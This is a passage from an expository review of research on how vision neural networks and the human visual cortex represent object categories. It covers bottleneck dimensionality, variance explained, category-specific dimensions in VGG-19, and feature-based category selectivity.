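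It is not very surprising that eight dimensions are enough for ten classes, because the averages of ten classes always fit into nine dimensions, just as three points always fit on a flat surface. Jha and colleagues got a more surprising result when they trained new networks that had to pass all their information through a narrow layer before classifying a picture. With eight units in that layer, accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was only about 1% lower than without the layer, even though eight dimensions are too few for each class to have its own.

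Networks needed more dimensions when the classes were more varied. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 81.1% with eight dimensions to 86.7% with the usual 512, levelling off at about 64 dimensions. Like the classifiers designed to share features, these networks adapted to the restriction during training, so an ordinary network may organise the same classes differently.

#### Variance and the number of dimensions

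Estimates of how many dimensions a network uses depend on what the dimensions are used to explain. *RePack then Refine* (2025) analysed DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, and found that the variance explained by its principal components rose quickly up to about 32 dimensions, while the remaining 700 or so added little. Jha and colleagues found no such early levelling off in VGG-19, although a few dimensions were enough to predict human ratings.

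A direction with little variance may still carry useful information, as *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) argues for the brain. The paper found that brain activity varies along very many dimensions, with variance falling off gradually, and that different people share these dimensions. A short list of dimensions that predicts similarity judgments well can therefore leave out much of what a visual system represents.

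### Dimensions that hardly vary within a category

A dimension that is important for objects in general may hardly vary within one category, and pruning would then tend to drop it. Suppose a dimension averages 10 for animals and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If half of the pictures show animals, 96% of the dimension's variance comes from the difference between animals and other things, leaving little to distinguish one animal from another.

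All objects could therefore share the 70 dimensions of VGG-16, while similarity among animals depends on one group of those dimensions and similarity among furniture depends on another. In that case, pruning would correctly select different information for each category.

Jha and colleagues tested this with the same ratings as Bavaresco and colleagues. For each of the six sets of pictures, they learned up to 64 weighted sums of VGG-19's 4,096 units that best predicted the ratings. Six such sums explained about 60% of the variation in the animal ratings.

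The main dimensions differed between categories. For animals, the first ran from non-mammals to mammals, and another separated birds from the rest. For vehicles, one dimension separated water transport from land transport. A difference between mammals and other animals cannot explain why two boats look alike, and dimensions learned from one category poorly predicted ratings across all six sets.

Jha and colleagues found that different categories shared some dimensions. When they compared the categories' 64-dimensional descriptions of the same pictures, the fruit and vegetable descriptions agreed best, followed by the animal and vehicle descriptions. They suspect that animals and vehicles agreed because pictures in both sets often include backgrounds such as grass, sky and water.

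A single model trained on the ratings from all six sets needed only a few dimensions to come close to its best performance. These worked well for animals, vehicles and the mixed set, but fruits, vegetables and furniture required more dimensions of their own. People had rated only pairs from the same set, so the dimensions had to predict differences within sets, not just separate animals from furniture. This is good evidence that categories share some of the dimensions along which their members differ, but the shared dimensions were clearly not enough for every category.

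#### How broad the category is

The same dimension can vary much more within a broad category than within a narrow one. In their 2026 study of 162 vision networks, Mahner and colleagues split each dimension's variance into variance between kinds of object, such as dogs or chairs, and variance between pictures of the same kind. They used 12 pictures for each of 1,854 kinds. For the dimensions that recurred most consistently across networks, about 78% of the variance was between kinds. For the dimensions most specific to one network, about 71% was between pictures of the same kind.

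So the dimensions that networks have most in common would help little to decide which two dogs look most alike. They could still help to compare animals in general, because the difference between dogs and ducks counts here as variance between kinds, but would be variance within the broad category of animals. The argument from low variation is therefore stronger for a narrow category such as dogs than for the broad categories in the pruning studies.

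#### Which dimensions explain category selectivity

Shared dimensions can also produce responses that look specific to a category. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026) studied this in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, using brain scans of three people who viewed pictures from hundreds of object categories. They measured how strongly each category engaged selective features, then tried to predict this from dimensions derived from human similarity judgments. They repeated the analysis on neural networks.

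A small set of dimensions, mostly to do with meaning, explained which categories had selective responses in the brain, while explaining this in the networks took a larger set of mostly visual dimensions. The rankings of categories by selectivity agreed only moderately between brains and networks. This fits Mahner and colleagues' 2024 finding that appearance matters more in networks than in human judgments. A feature that seems specific to one category may thus reflect a combination of visual properties that other categories also have. The conference abstract does not give the number of dimensions in either set, so the size of the shared pool cannot be determined from it.

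Applying supervised pruning to the 70 dimensions of VGG-16 instead of its 4,096 units would test the idea more directly. Far fewer of the dimensions should be interchangeable, so redundancy would have less effect on the count of how many categories select each one. Researchers could also check how much each dimension varies within a category, to see whether pruning dropped it because it was irrelevant or because it was nearly constant across those pictures.
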